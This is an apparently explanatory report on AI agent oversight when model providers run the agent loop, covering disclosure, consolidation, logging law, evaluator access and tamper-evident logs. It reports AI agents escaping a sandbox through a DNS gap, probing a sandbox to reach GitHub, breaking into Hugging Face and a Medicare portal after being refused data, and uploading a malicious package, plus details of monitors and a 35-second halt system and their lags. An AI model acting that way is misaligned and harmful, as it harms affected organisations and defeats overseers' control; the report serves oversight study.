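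Whether the code is public matters more to a researcher than who runs the loop. Khan could test six frameworks without permission because their code was public. With a hosted agent, a researcher can compare inputs and outputs but can't tell whether an unexpected result came from the model, the harness or a safety filter.

Whoever owns the loop, the affected person can see little of what went wrong. The customer knows that her order didn't arrive, but for the rest she depends on what the shop chooses to explain, unless the law entitles her to more. She may not know that an agent was involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI.

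Other companies' websites can have the same problem. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they come from. If an agent without such a signature placed a false order, the website's owner might not know which company to ask for a log.

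### What companies publish about their agents

Third parties without a contract or a court order have to rely on what companies publish. The Index covers information available up to 31 December 2025 and has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. The current version of the paper lists 227 fields (17 per cent) without any public information, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the number as 198. For the eight fields on safety, public information is missing in 135 of 240 cases (56 per cent).

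| Published information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| Open-source harness or framework | 7 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The traces are for an agent's users, so outsiders may still not get them. The shortage of safety reports on the agent itself is probably the most serious gap, because testing the model alone can't show whether a hook crashes, a summary drops the $500 rule or a refund goes out during an approval pause.

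Disclosure varies widely between companies. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but in only one for the agents from Moonshot and Manus. Business agents, the closest to the shop's, had the most gaps, with 66 per cent of their safety fields empty, compared with 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents.

Staufer and colleagues used public documents and demos and didn't test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. An empty field therefore doesn't prove that a company skipped a test. Some companies may have done more than they published, and others may have published more since the survey.

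A filled field can also contain very little information. HubSpot reports that the security firm PacketLabs tested Breeze for weaknesses, but HubSpot doesn't publish the methods or results. A business choosing an agent to handle its orders could confirm that the test took place, but not whether the testers tried to make the agent cancel the wrong order.

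## Does it help or hinder oversight when the provider also owns the loop?

A provider that also owns the loop can usually give an agent more oversight, but that oversight is less independent. Oversight increases when someone checks more of the agent's actions, can see more when checking, and can stop an action in time. It becomes less independent if the company being checked can switch off the check, change the record or decide what the checker may read.

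Suppose the shop moves from a loop without any checks to Claude Managed Agents, and connects its order system through MCP. The $1,200 cancellation now waits for approval by default, and Anthropic keeps a log that the shop can't edit. Both changes help an auditor investigating the shop. But if the customer suspects a fault in Claude or in Anthropic's harness, the main record of the run belongs to Anthropic, the company under suspicion.

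### How far has consolidation gone?

Anthropic lists Notion, Asana, Atlassian, Sentry and Rakuten among the customers of Managed Agents. The first four sell software to other businesses, so Anthropic's loop can run inside another company's product. People who assign a task to Claude from a Notion task board may not know that Anthropic runs the harness as well as the model.

The hosted service is also cheap. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a session is active, on top of the usual price of the model, so an agent that ran non-stop for 30 days would cost about $58 extra. Few companies could build and maintain their own harness for that amount. In Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, the service raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over a standard loop.

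Coding tools have consolidated too. Developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed not to favor any company's models, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI division to speed up its model training. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that the deal valued Cursor at $60 billion.

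SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build, and Cursor's harness now also powers SpaceX's terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). A harness that used to connect developers to several competing providers now belongs to one of them. Grok Build's new interface can run dozens or hundreds of agents in parallel, far more than one person can follow. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes verification as the growing bottleneck in this kind of work. Software will probably do much of that verification, which makes it more important who owns the harness.

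Providers can also restrict harnesses they don't own. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. AlternativeTo reports that OpenAI has since extended access without announcing a new end date. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Grok Build, but they can't count on them next year. Other limits are technical, such as the errors that recent Claude models return when a harness changes earlier messages.

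Developers still have alternatives. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness, several orchestration frameworks are open source, and customers in Anthropic's private beta can run the whole Managed Agents service themselves. Grok Build's terminal tool still supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. These examples suggest that consolidation is mostly a matter of convenience so far and that a developer with enough staff can still avoid it, though they don't show what share of agents run in a provider's loop.

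### What a provider can add

A provider can protect developers who would never write an approval check themselves. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 shops whose agents cancel orders, if each shop writes its own loop, perhaps 600 add an approval check and 400 don't. If each check is broken on one day in 1,000, about 401 shops have no working check on an average day. If all 1,000 shops instead use one hosted service that requires approval by default, and its check is just as reliable, the average falls to one.

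These numbers are invented, but the advantage is large whenever many developers would otherwise have no check. It also depends on which tools require approval by default. Managed Agents requires approval for MCP tools but not for its built-in shell, so a shop whose agent cancelled orders by running a script in that shell would still have no check.

#### Monitoring a whole run

A provider can also check a run as a whole. OpenAI argues that checking single actions is no longer enough for agents that work for hours or days, because it doesn't track what the actions are meant to achieve together. In one case, a model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A reviewer who saw only one command at a time could easily have mistaken the search for ordinary debugging.

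OpenAI tested its newer monitoring by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the cases and rated the misses itself. Replaying known misbehaviour also can't show how well the monitor would catch new kinds.

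Such monitoring needs a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that OpenAI has expanded it to all training and evaluation runs with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. The monitor reads the model's step-by-step reasoning, which providers withhold from developers, so the shop couldn't build an equivalent for a closed model however much it spent. The 20 per cent figure covers OpenAI's internal research, so a customer can't infer from it how closely OpenAI watches the customer's own agent.

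#### Patterns, fixes and blame

Some attacks are easier to recognise across many shops. If someone planted the same instruction in customers' notes at 50 shops, the provider could notice the matching notes, while each shop might notice one odd cancellation. But a provider can do much of this without owning the loop, because every shop that uses its model already sends it the prompts. Owning the loop also gives the provider a record of what the harness did with the model's replies, and a way to stop the run. It also means one company stores more of the customers' private data.

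Repairs also reach customers faster when the provider runs the loop. When Anthropic closed the gap that let a tool call proceed while a hook was still deciding, every developer using the SDK had to install the new version. In a hosted service, the provider can repair the harness once for everyone. A faulty update would reach everyone the same way, so customers should rerun their tests regularly even if they have changed nothing themselves.

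A single owner also has less room to shift blame. If the shop ran the harness and the $500 rule disappeared during compaction, Anthropic could blame the shop's code and the shop could blame Claude. If Anthropic runs both, only Anthropic's system could have dropped the rule. Having one responsible company helps the customer only if someone outside that company can get the evidence, and the shop would still struggle to prove that the rule was dropped because the event log doesn't contain the finished prompt.

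### What outsiders can lose

The most serious objection to consolidation concerns the record of what agents did. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

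The researchers didn't need OpenAI's logs because the wiki kept its own. The case is therefore good evidence for the value of a record outside the provider's control, but it doesn't show how many other incidents left no public trace, since an agent that only read pages would have left no edit history.

Developer-run loops have the same weakness, though, because the shop can rewrite its own log. Anthropic's log is better evidence of what the shop's employee decided, but not of whether Claude ignored her decision. The safest arrangement is for both companies to keep a copy, so that neither can change the only record.

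#### One fault, many customers

In the example of the 1,000 shops, the hosted service left an average of one shop a day without a working check. That average comes from 999 days with no failures and one day on which every shop lost its check. An attacker who knew about the fault could exploit all 1,000 shops on that day.

Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) reports that Australia's financial regulator reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds in late 2025 and found that they relied too heavily on outside AI vendors. The finding covers AI vendors in general, so it doesn't establish that hosted agents are worse than other AI services.

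A provider can reduce the danger by separating its controls. After several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company concluded that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of each other. This protects against technical faults, such as one broken server disabling both the monitor and the network filter, but OpenAI's managers could still change all the controls. The shop's own limit in the order system is independent of both the provider's systems and its managers.

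#### The cost of leaving

A customer who can easily leave has more leverage to demand a missing hook or a longer log. Leaving is harder when the harness and model are sold together. Anthropic notes that compaction, tool execution and caching work differently on Claude than on other models, so a new harness needs retuning. Managed Agents can also build up memories from earlier sessions through a scheduled process called Dreaming. A customer who left after a year would have to move those memories or start again without them.

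Competition makes switching providers easier. 凤凰网 reports that Grok Build can import settings from Claude Code and continue earlier sessions from Claude Code and Codex. That saves a lot of work, but the shop would still have to retest its checks after switching.

#### Checks that depend on permission

When the provider owns the loop, it decides which events outsiders can see and which calls they can block. If Anthropic removed the event for a proposed tool call, the shop's approval program would stop working, and the shop couldn't add the event back. If the shop wrote its own loop, the provider would mostly control just the model.

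That power can still be considerable, as Cursor's users discovered. OpenAI justified its decision partly on safety grounds. It normally signs custom contracts with large partners to ensure that they follow its terms and that their products are safe at scale. It didn't trust SpaceX to honour one because, it said, Musk's companies had broken contracts before. A provider can therefore use its control over the model to demand better checks from a harness's owner, but it can also use it against a competitor, and OpenAI's Codex competes directly with Cursor. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

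Some checks, such as the $500 limit in the order system, don't need the provider's permission at all.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The agent sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence:

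| Time after the agent's first successful question | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | A monitor raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | An employee acknowledges the alert |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the measures the company has adopted since then. Training now runs without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

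OpenAI also built a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the job. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or has the job paused, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
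3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each request afresh. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate. The system fails closed, so if Control Room crashes, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs get no more output until Control Room is working again.

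This is a good example of oversight that only a model's host can provide. A research agent can't continue its loop without the model, however well it has hidden a program elsewhere on the network. Failing closed also gives OpenAI's engineers a reason to keep the system working, because their own jobs stop when it breaks.

But the 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to stop the job. In September, the alert came after 12 minutes, and most of the remaining time passed between the alert and the manual stop. A faster switch would have made little difference if nobody had used it, so the link between the monitor and Control Room matters at least as much as the switch's speed.

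Like an interrupt in Managed Agents, the halt may come too late to stop a command already running. An agent that made one tool call every five seconds could make seven more in 35 seconds.

The system covers OpenAI's research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI runs its customer services on a separate, more centralised design with its own means of taking a model offline. The case therefore doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would stop a customer's agent. It is also weaker evidence for consolidation than it appears, because the power to refuse the next request comes from hosting the model. OpenAI could refuse requests from a harness the shop wrote itself, as long as it could identify which requests came from the agent.

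Control Room increases the amount of oversight but doesn't make it more independent, because OpenAI trains the model, runs the monitor and operates the switch.

### The Medicare portal

In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. It broke in after failing to get non-public data from one agency, and retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

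| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
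| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which supports the argument for keeping complete logs in one place. The agency appears not to have known about the breach until OpenAI emailed it, and might never have found out without that review. If 1,000 small developers had run the agents, many would have had neither the logs nor the staff for such a review.

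Even with the log, OpenAI didn't disclose the breach quickly. It knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and then it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government added to the delay, because its senior officials didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

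OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency could check part of this in its own systems, and it confirmed that the weakness was real. But it couldn't read the agent's full session log unless OpenAI supplied it. OpenAI's offer of a briefing and supporting evidence was helpful, but it let OpenAI choose what to include.

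We can't conclude from this case that a different owner would have disclosed the breach sooner. A developer who discovered that its agent had broken into a government portal would also have reasons to keep quiet. We also can't use the case to estimate how often customers' agents cause similar breaches, because this agent ran without the usual safeguards.

Later events suggest that outside pressure matters. OpenAI emailed the agency less than a week after the report on the German wiki, and published its account of the 20 September escape after only five days. The timing doesn't prove that the researchers caused the change, but OpenAI had responded to their report by promising a framework for disclosing such incidents. TechRadar quotes the company as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. Without one, the company that holds the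 log also decides how serious an incident must be before anyone else hears about it.

### Anthropic's account of its own intrusions

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

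Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The assessment shows how much a provider can learn when it owns the whole system. Anthropic could compare what the models knew, what they did and how the test was set up. An outside investigator with only the malicious package could have established the damage, but probably not whether the model had noticed signs that its target was real. The account is also more credible because Anthropic published a conclusion unfavourable to its own models.

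But Anthropic trained the models, arranged the tests, held the records and wrote the assessment. Its finding that the models concealed nothing needs an independent check more than any other, because an outsider can't confirm it from the affected systems alone. The assessment also doesn't prove that a self-run test is safe. Stronger network limits could have contained the models whatever they believed about the simulation, and ideally someone other than the test's designers would have confirmed that the limits worked.

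eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta, like Anthropic, has disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests. These companies all chose to publish, so we can't infer from the public cases how many incidents a less forthcoming company might have kept to itself.

### When the customer distrusts the provider

The United States government has treated a provider's influence over its own model as a danger. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

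*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the appeals court ruling still stood in mid-November.

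The ruling shows that at least one court considers provider control a serious concern for customers. The concern would be greater if the provider also ran the loop, because it could then change the tools, stop a session or alter the prompt without retraining the model. Running the harness on the customer's own servers would remove those powers, but no choice of harness can remove the influence the provider has through training.

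But the case doesn't show that taking power away from providers improves oversight. The restrictions Anthropic wanted would have been a check on the Pentagon. Without them, the Pentagon has more freedom in how it uses a model, and the people affected by that use have one check fewer. Similarly, if the shop moved to its own harness to escape a rule that Anthropic enforced, it would be more independent of Anthropic, but the customer with the $1,200 order would be no better protected unless someone other than the shop could check what the agent did.

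## How can outsiders get a place in a loop they do not own?

The customer whose $1,200 order the agent cancelled controls no part of the loop, and neither does an auditor or regulator who takes up her complaint. A law can give them a right to records, or the company can agree to give them access. An interface can let an outsider answer the agent's approval requests. Outsiders can also hold evidence that makes the company's log hard to rewrite.

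### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight and logs for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists fields such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and access to education, and Annex I covers regulated products. The shop's agent that cancels duplicate orders almost certainly isn't high-risk, but a second agent that ranked job applicants would be.

The Act uses "provider" differently than AI companies do. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system. A shop that built its own hiring agent on Claude would be both, and Anthropic would be its supplier. In the table, "system provider" means a provider in the Act's sense.

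| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | System provider | Design it so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19 | System provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

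These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the fields in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system in use before the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Models and harnesses change every few weeks, so whether it does may depend largely on whether regulators treat a new version of either as a significant change.

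Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Smaller companies should face lower fines.

### Can a developer comply when the provider runs the loop?

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In a self-written loop, that covers everything the harness records. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic stores the log, but the deployer can fetch the events and decide when to delete them, so it can probably comply by keeping them for six months. A deployer using the Claude Agent SDK needs to take more care because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default.

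The shop doesn't control a hosted agent's full prompts and raw reasoning, and Anthropic might have no duty to keep them because it isn't the system provider in this case. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. The shop's log could therefore satisfy the Act without showing why the agent rejected an applicant.

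Stopping the agent is harder. The European Commission's *Article 14* calls for a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. An interrupt in Managed Agents can come too late, so the shop would be safer requiring approval before the agent sends any rejection. The shop should also be able to prove that someone does the reviewing. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, an organisation chart isn't enough. The evidence should include a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers a review and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

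The amended Act gives the shop some help with its supplier. The system provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply. Failing to agree can now lead to a fine. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so the shop couldn't demand such an agreement from the maker of an open-source framework. A small shop will probably have to accept Anthropic's standard terms anyway.

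Regulators get stronger powers when one company owns both the model and the system. With some exceptions, the European Commission's AI Office then supervises the system provider directly. It can order the company to provide access to the system, explain it and retain data. It can also inspect premises in the EU, appoint outside auditors and charge the company for the cost. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

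The AI Office would normally oversee a finished hiring agent sold by Anthropic, while a national authority would oversee one that the shop built on Claude. Hosted agents may make it unclear which authority is responsible, because the shop might write only the instructions while Anthropic supplies almost everything else.

Even these powers mostly help after something has gone wrong. They don't put a regulator in the loop when the agent proposes an action. The people affected get even less. Under Article 26, the shop would have to tell job applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, but the article gives the customer with the $1,200 order no right to be told.

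### Reporting incidents

A reporting duty can alert outsiders to an incident they would otherwise never discover. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system provider and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest ones sooner.

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. It therefore did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the main model involved was an unreleased internal one.

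Some US states have their own reporting rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

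These laws have high thresholds. California's law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a wrongly cancelled order wouldn't qualify. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public may not learn what a company reported.

State officials can also use general investigative powers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, and that other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Investigators can use a subpoena to get records that a company would prefer not to share, but they have to know about the incident first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked and what the agents did.

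### What evaluators have received by agreement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had much deeper access than any of these laws guarantees to the public. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe two examples.

| | Frontier risk pilot | Hugging Face investigation |
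|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Models | Each company's most capable internal model | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards, but not the internal model mainly responsible |
| Reasoning | Raw reasoning from the models | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning |
| Other material | Non-public information on how the companies use and monitor AI | More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine researchers |
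| What the company could remove from the public report | Non-public information about itself | Non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work |

The Hugging Face investigation shows why evaluators need to be able to ask for more data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196.

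To test whether the new set was complete, they randomly selected 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could test the shop's log the same way, by selecting 100 cancellations from the order system and looking for each one in the log.

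The investigators still depended on OpenAI. They couldn't search its infrastructure themselves, and their agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

Reading so much material was expensive. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied free, and METR took no payment. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the incident. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An evaluator with fewer resources might be unable to analyse the same transcripts.

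#### Who can withdraw the access?

Each company could leave the pilot without any public announcement until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company dropped out. No participant could veto the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. In the pilot, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. These admissions make METR more credible, but they also show why investigators who rely on voluntary access aren't fully independent.

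The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. A standing agreement to do this would help, because a company that kept evaluators out would then be breaking a commitment, whereas now it can just decline to invite them.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees willing to talk. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported for the Associated Press on 9 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

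OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told that OpenAI fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

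The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, even from an evaluator it has invited. But the researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen whatever the reason for the dismissals. If employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less. Access agreements should therefore specify what staff may share and protect those who stay within those limits.

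### Letting an outsider answer the approval request

An evaluator usually arrives after the event, but an independent reviewer could decide on the $1,200 cancellation before it happened. The arrangement below is hypothetical, though it uses existing features of Claude Managed Agents:

1. Claude calls `cancel_order` through MCP, and the session pauses for approval.
2. An automatic notice goes to a program run by an outside reviewing firm.
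3. The program looks up the order and shows it to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer's program answers "allow" or "deny", with a reason for any refusal.
5. The agent cancels the order or receives the refusal.

Anthropic designed the approval request for the developer's application to answer, but the shop could let another company's program answer it instead. An ordinary session waits indefinitely, so a slow reviewer would delay the cancellation but not let it go through without approval. Calls within a workflow run wait only as long as the run lasts.

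The earlier workload of 80 reviews a day takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, which would cost the shop $160 at an assumed $60 an hour. The firm would also need access to the order system and therefore to customers' data. Few shops would pay for that to check cancellations, but a hospital or bank might for its riskiest actions.

The weak point is that the shop could still answer the request itself. The confirmation, as Anthropic documents it, identifies the call and gives the verdict but has no field for the reviewer's name. The shop could also change the policy to `always_allow` for new sessions, and the outside firm would receive no more requests.

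An auditor could detect the policy change, because Anthropic's log normally records which policy applied to each call. If `cancel_order` had run under `always_allow`, the event would show it. This doesn't work for custom tools, whose events don't record a permission check. So although a custom tool gives the shop the most control over the $500 limit, an outsider has less evidence in Anthropic's log that anyone applied the limit.

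The reviewer's approval would be harder to bypass if another company required it. For example, the payment company could require the reviewing firm's digital signature on any refund above $500. The shop then couldn't send such a refund alone, even if it rewrote its entire harness. The payment company and the reviewing firm would have to agree to this, and the shop would have to accept that large refunds could be delayed if the reviewing firm was unavailable.

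### Records that work with different tools

An outside reviewer with 50 clients wouldn't want to write a separate program for every provider and framework. Common formats reduce that work, but they don't ensure that the records contain what the reviewer needs.

The Open Responses standard requires providers to put their name on any entry types they add, so a reviewer can at least see whose documentation to read. Each entry shows whether it is complete, but the standard doesn't require anyone to store it or to include the model's reasoning.

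MCP does the same job for tool calls. In 2025, its specification recommended that clients log tool use for auditing and that a person be able to refuse a call, but a harness could follow the format without doing either.

OpenAI's SDK can export its traces to OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard that has naming conventions for AI. Under those conventions in late 2025, a record of the third cancellation would normally have shown that the agent ran a tool called `cancel_order`. It would have included the call's arguments and result only if the developer had switched them on. Without them, the reviewer would know that the agent had cancelled an order but not which one. There are good privacy reasons for that default, so a contract or regulation that relies on these records should list the fields that the developer must include.

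### A log that reveals later changes

A complete log is of limited use if its owner can rewrite it. Help Net Security suggests that companies ask whether their logs can survive tampering, although Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to do so.

One solution is a hash chain. A hash function turns the text of an entry into a short fingerprint, and in a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, all the later fingerprints change too.

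A toy version uses three-digit fingerprints. Suppose the employee refused to cancel the $1,200 order. Each entry's code is the amount times ten, plus 1 if the agent cancelled the order or 2 if the employee refused. The next fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the code and 7 times the previous fingerprint.

| Log entry | Code | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 order, cancelled | 401 | 7 × 0 + 401 = 401 | 401 |
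| $90 order, cancelled | 901 | 7 × 401 + 901 = 3,708 | 708 |
| $1,200 order, refused | 12,002 | 7 × 708 + 12,002 = 16,958 | 958 |
| $60 order, cancelled | 601 | 7 × 958 + 601 = 7,307 | 307 |

At the end of the day, the shop sends the last fingerprint, 307, to an auditor. Later, the customer complains that the agent cancelled her order anyway, and the shop changes "refused" to "cancelled" in its log. This changes the third fingerprint to 957 and the last to 300. The auditor recalculates the chain, gets 300 instead of 307, and knows the log has changed.

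This works only because the auditor has a copy of the last fingerprint. If the shop kept the only copy, it could replace 307 with 300. The shop could also rewrite the day's entries before sending anything, so it should send fingerprints often. It should also sign each one digitally so that it can't later deny having sent it.

Three digits would be far too few in practice, because a forger could easily find a false entry that produced the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints. Each takes 32 bytes, so the fingerprints for a day's 8,000 tool calls would need only 256 kilobytes. The auditor doesn't have to store customers' data, but the shop must keep the original entries because nobody can reconstruct them from the fingerprints.

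Privacy law may require the shop to delete a customer's note, which would break a chain that included its text. The shop can avoid this by storing the note separately and putting only its fingerprint in the log. It should calculate the fingerprint with a random secret so that nobody can use it to guess the text. The shop can then delete the note and the secret without affecting the chain.

#### Events that never enter the log

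A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the shop had left out the $1,200 order from the start, the chain would have gone from 708 to 557 (7 × 708 + 601 = 5,557). The auditor would have received 557, and every later check would have succeeded.

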